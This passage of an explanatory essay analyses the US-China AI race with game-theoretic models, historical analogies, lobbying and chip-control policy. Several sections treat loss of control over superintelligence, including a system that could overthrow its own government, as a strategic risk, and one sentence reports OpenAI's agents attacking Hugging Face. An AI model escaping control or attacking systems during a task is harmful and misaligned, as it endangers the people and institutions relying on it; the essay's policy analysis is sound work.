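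Other proposals are meant to make losing less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put avoiding disaster ahead of winning, partly by developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. In the earlier example, if better defences limited the leader's chance of winning to 65%, the follower would get 35 by waiting and would no longer gain by attacking. Such defences also require less trust than a treaty, because a state can build them alone.

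### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* summarises this argument as "if we don't build it, then they will" and then disputes it.

Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The table uses their illustrative payoffs for this dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in the payoff from racing alone.

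| A state's payoff if | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 12 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

The dispute is therefore mostly about how good it would be for a state to race alone and win. Katzke and Futerman rate this outcome low because the winner would have to survive three dangers: an attack by its rival, the loss of control over its own AI, and the concentration of domestic power in whoever commanded the system. A system powerful enough to defeat every army could also overthrow the government that built it. These dangers grow with the power gained by winning, so a state that races because it expects to gain more power should also expect the dangers to be greater.

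In a trust dilemma, a state can have good reason to hold back without being certain that its rival will too. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p exceeds 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But their conclusion depends on the large payoff, 10, that they assign to mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 2.1, p would have to exceed 91%.

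Their example shows how a state that fears AI might still build it. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they develop superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will develop it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. They would hold back if verification reduced the chance of China developing it to below 10%.

Verification would also have to avoid exposing military secrets, a problem that has made arms control rare. Katzke and Futerman think verification would be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need data centres that satellites can see and would not yet be part of the wider economy. They concede that verification could become harder if developers learned to train such a system on smaller or scattered clusters. The largest data centres are already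 commercial, so an inspector would have to know both where they were and what they were computing.

A government that believes in the rewards of winning the AI race but not in the dangers still faces a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue global AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Even in a trust dilemma, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two states may keep racing when both would prefer to stop.

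Two RAND studies also suggest that the game that best describes the race depends on what governments expect. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) uses one model to compare strategies under different beliefs about costs and timing, and includes the income a state earns before anyone reaches AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that accumulating dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

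### Four possible outcomes

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much states must fear losing control of their AI before they stop racing. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses gives up speed for complete safety but can still win. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states equally.

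Winning safely is worth 1, and in a winner-take-all contest, losing safely is worth 0. A loss of control has a payoff of −C for each state, so C = 5 means it is five times as bad as winning is good. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one state is and how uncertain the technology is. With uncertainty set at 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses has an 82% chance of winning, according to the formula in the paper's appendix.

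Suppose C = 5. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by also pausing, because it wins half the time. By racing it gets

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5) = 0.08

so it pauses. If its rival races, the state expects −0.43 by pausing and −0.33 by racing, so it races. Both outcomes are stable, although both states would much rather pause.

The table shows the results for other values of C. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states were equally cautious.

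| Stable outcome | Equal states | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Leader pauses, follower races | never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes preemption, trust, subversion and safe harmony. In subversion, the leader is careful because it will probably win anyway, but the follower races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth the danger when C is 2. A lead therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but a large one can still help because it lowers the value of C above which a joint pause is the only stable outcome from 8.9 to 3.6.

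A smaller prize also makes pausing easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states can both pause once C reaches 0.8, and will certainly pause above 5.9. In the winner-take-all case, doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of winning.

Roussel and his co-authors assumed a 15% risk after looking at surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction was around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. If the risk were only 5%, the range of C in which equal states could either race or pause would narrow to between 2.9 and 5.2. It narrows at both ends because the model assumes that a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

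The model probably makes pausing look too attractive. In it, a paused state avoids all danger from its own AI and still wins half the time against an equal rival, whereas a real moratorium would stop both states from winning for as long as it lasted. The model also has only one round, so neither state can respond if the other starts to race. It is better evidence that racing is not always in a state's interest than that a moratorium is achievable.

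Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite polls, expert warnings and the AI safety institutes created in 2023 and 2024. But Trump revoked one of their main examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, on his first day back in office, according to Transformer.

### When belief is enough

A state can escalate in response to a threat that does not exist. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, after satellites had photographed more of the Soviet Union, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built many more of its own.

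Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. Groups that have privileged information and stand to gain from competition have often exaggerated foreign threats, and much of the lobbying about China now comes from technology companies. The publication Transformer traces this lobbying back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the US Senate about a scandal over his company's handling of personal data, said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

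Military suppliers also benefited from fear of China. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies did not necessarily create that fear, since a real threat would also have increased spending.

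Wang and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with a third author. The paper warns against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Schmidt had earlier chaired a national commission that called for the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold. These positions are compatible if one side can compete hard without appearing to seek a monopoly, but a rival that sees only the spending may not recognize the difference.

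Transformer also describes how the ideas behind premises 2 and 3 reached the White House. Under Biden, officials became concerned that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Some of these officials came from research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder. This history is some of the best evidence for premise 4, because officials who accepted the earlier premises adopted a policy of holding China back years before anyone could know whether those premises were true.

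There is much less evidence that Beijing is in the same race. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative that it is trying to do so. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion. Alibaba's plans are not necessarily the government's, but Beijing may take American companies' plans as seriously as if they were Washington's.

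Public statements cannot settle whether China is preparing a sprint. A government with a secret project would also say little about it, and one with too few chips might prefer to talk about practical applications until it had more. The visible evidence so far fits a China that wants strong AI and industrial power better than one preparing a sprint. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if Chinese leaders come to believe the United States is racing to dominate them.

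### Escalation and restraint so far

The clearest escalation came in October 2022, when the Biden administration introduced broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer reports that fear of AGI was part of the motive. Washington sees the controls as protecting its lead, but they can make a future loss of power look larger and more certain to Beijing, which is the condition under which the commitment problem becomes dangerous.

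An extreme example is the 1941 oil embargo against Japan, which expected to grow weaker as its reserves ran down and attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later. Unlike a country without oil, a country without the best chips can still function and make less advanced ones. China has responded to the chip controls by building up its own chip industry, renting computers abroad and copying American models, and has not used force in the four years since they began. But Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

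*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues that hostile American moves tend to provoke responses, and cites the Soviet Union's pursuit of the atomic bomb after the Manhattan Project. The Soviet programme began during the Second World War, but the bombing of Hiroshima made it far more urgent.

However, the United States has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a small lead in AI would decide the future would be unlikely to let its companies sell a rival the means to catch up. Either American leaders do not fully believe premises 2 and 3, or they sometimes give more weight to other interests, such as Nvidia's sales and trade relations with China.

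In September 2026 the two governments also took a step towards restraint. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

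An incident channel could prevent some of the misunderstandings that lead to war. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese network by accident, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, American officials could explain what had happened before Beijing decided it was sabotage. But the channel does not solve the commitment problem, because neither government has agreed to limit what it builds or to let the other check. In the same month, Trump said the United States was leading China and would "continue to do so".

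The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November, the month of the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit (APEC) in Shenzhen. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, even modest progress on inspecting the largest data centres would help more than another declaration, because each side needs evidence of what the other is building before it can safely hold back.
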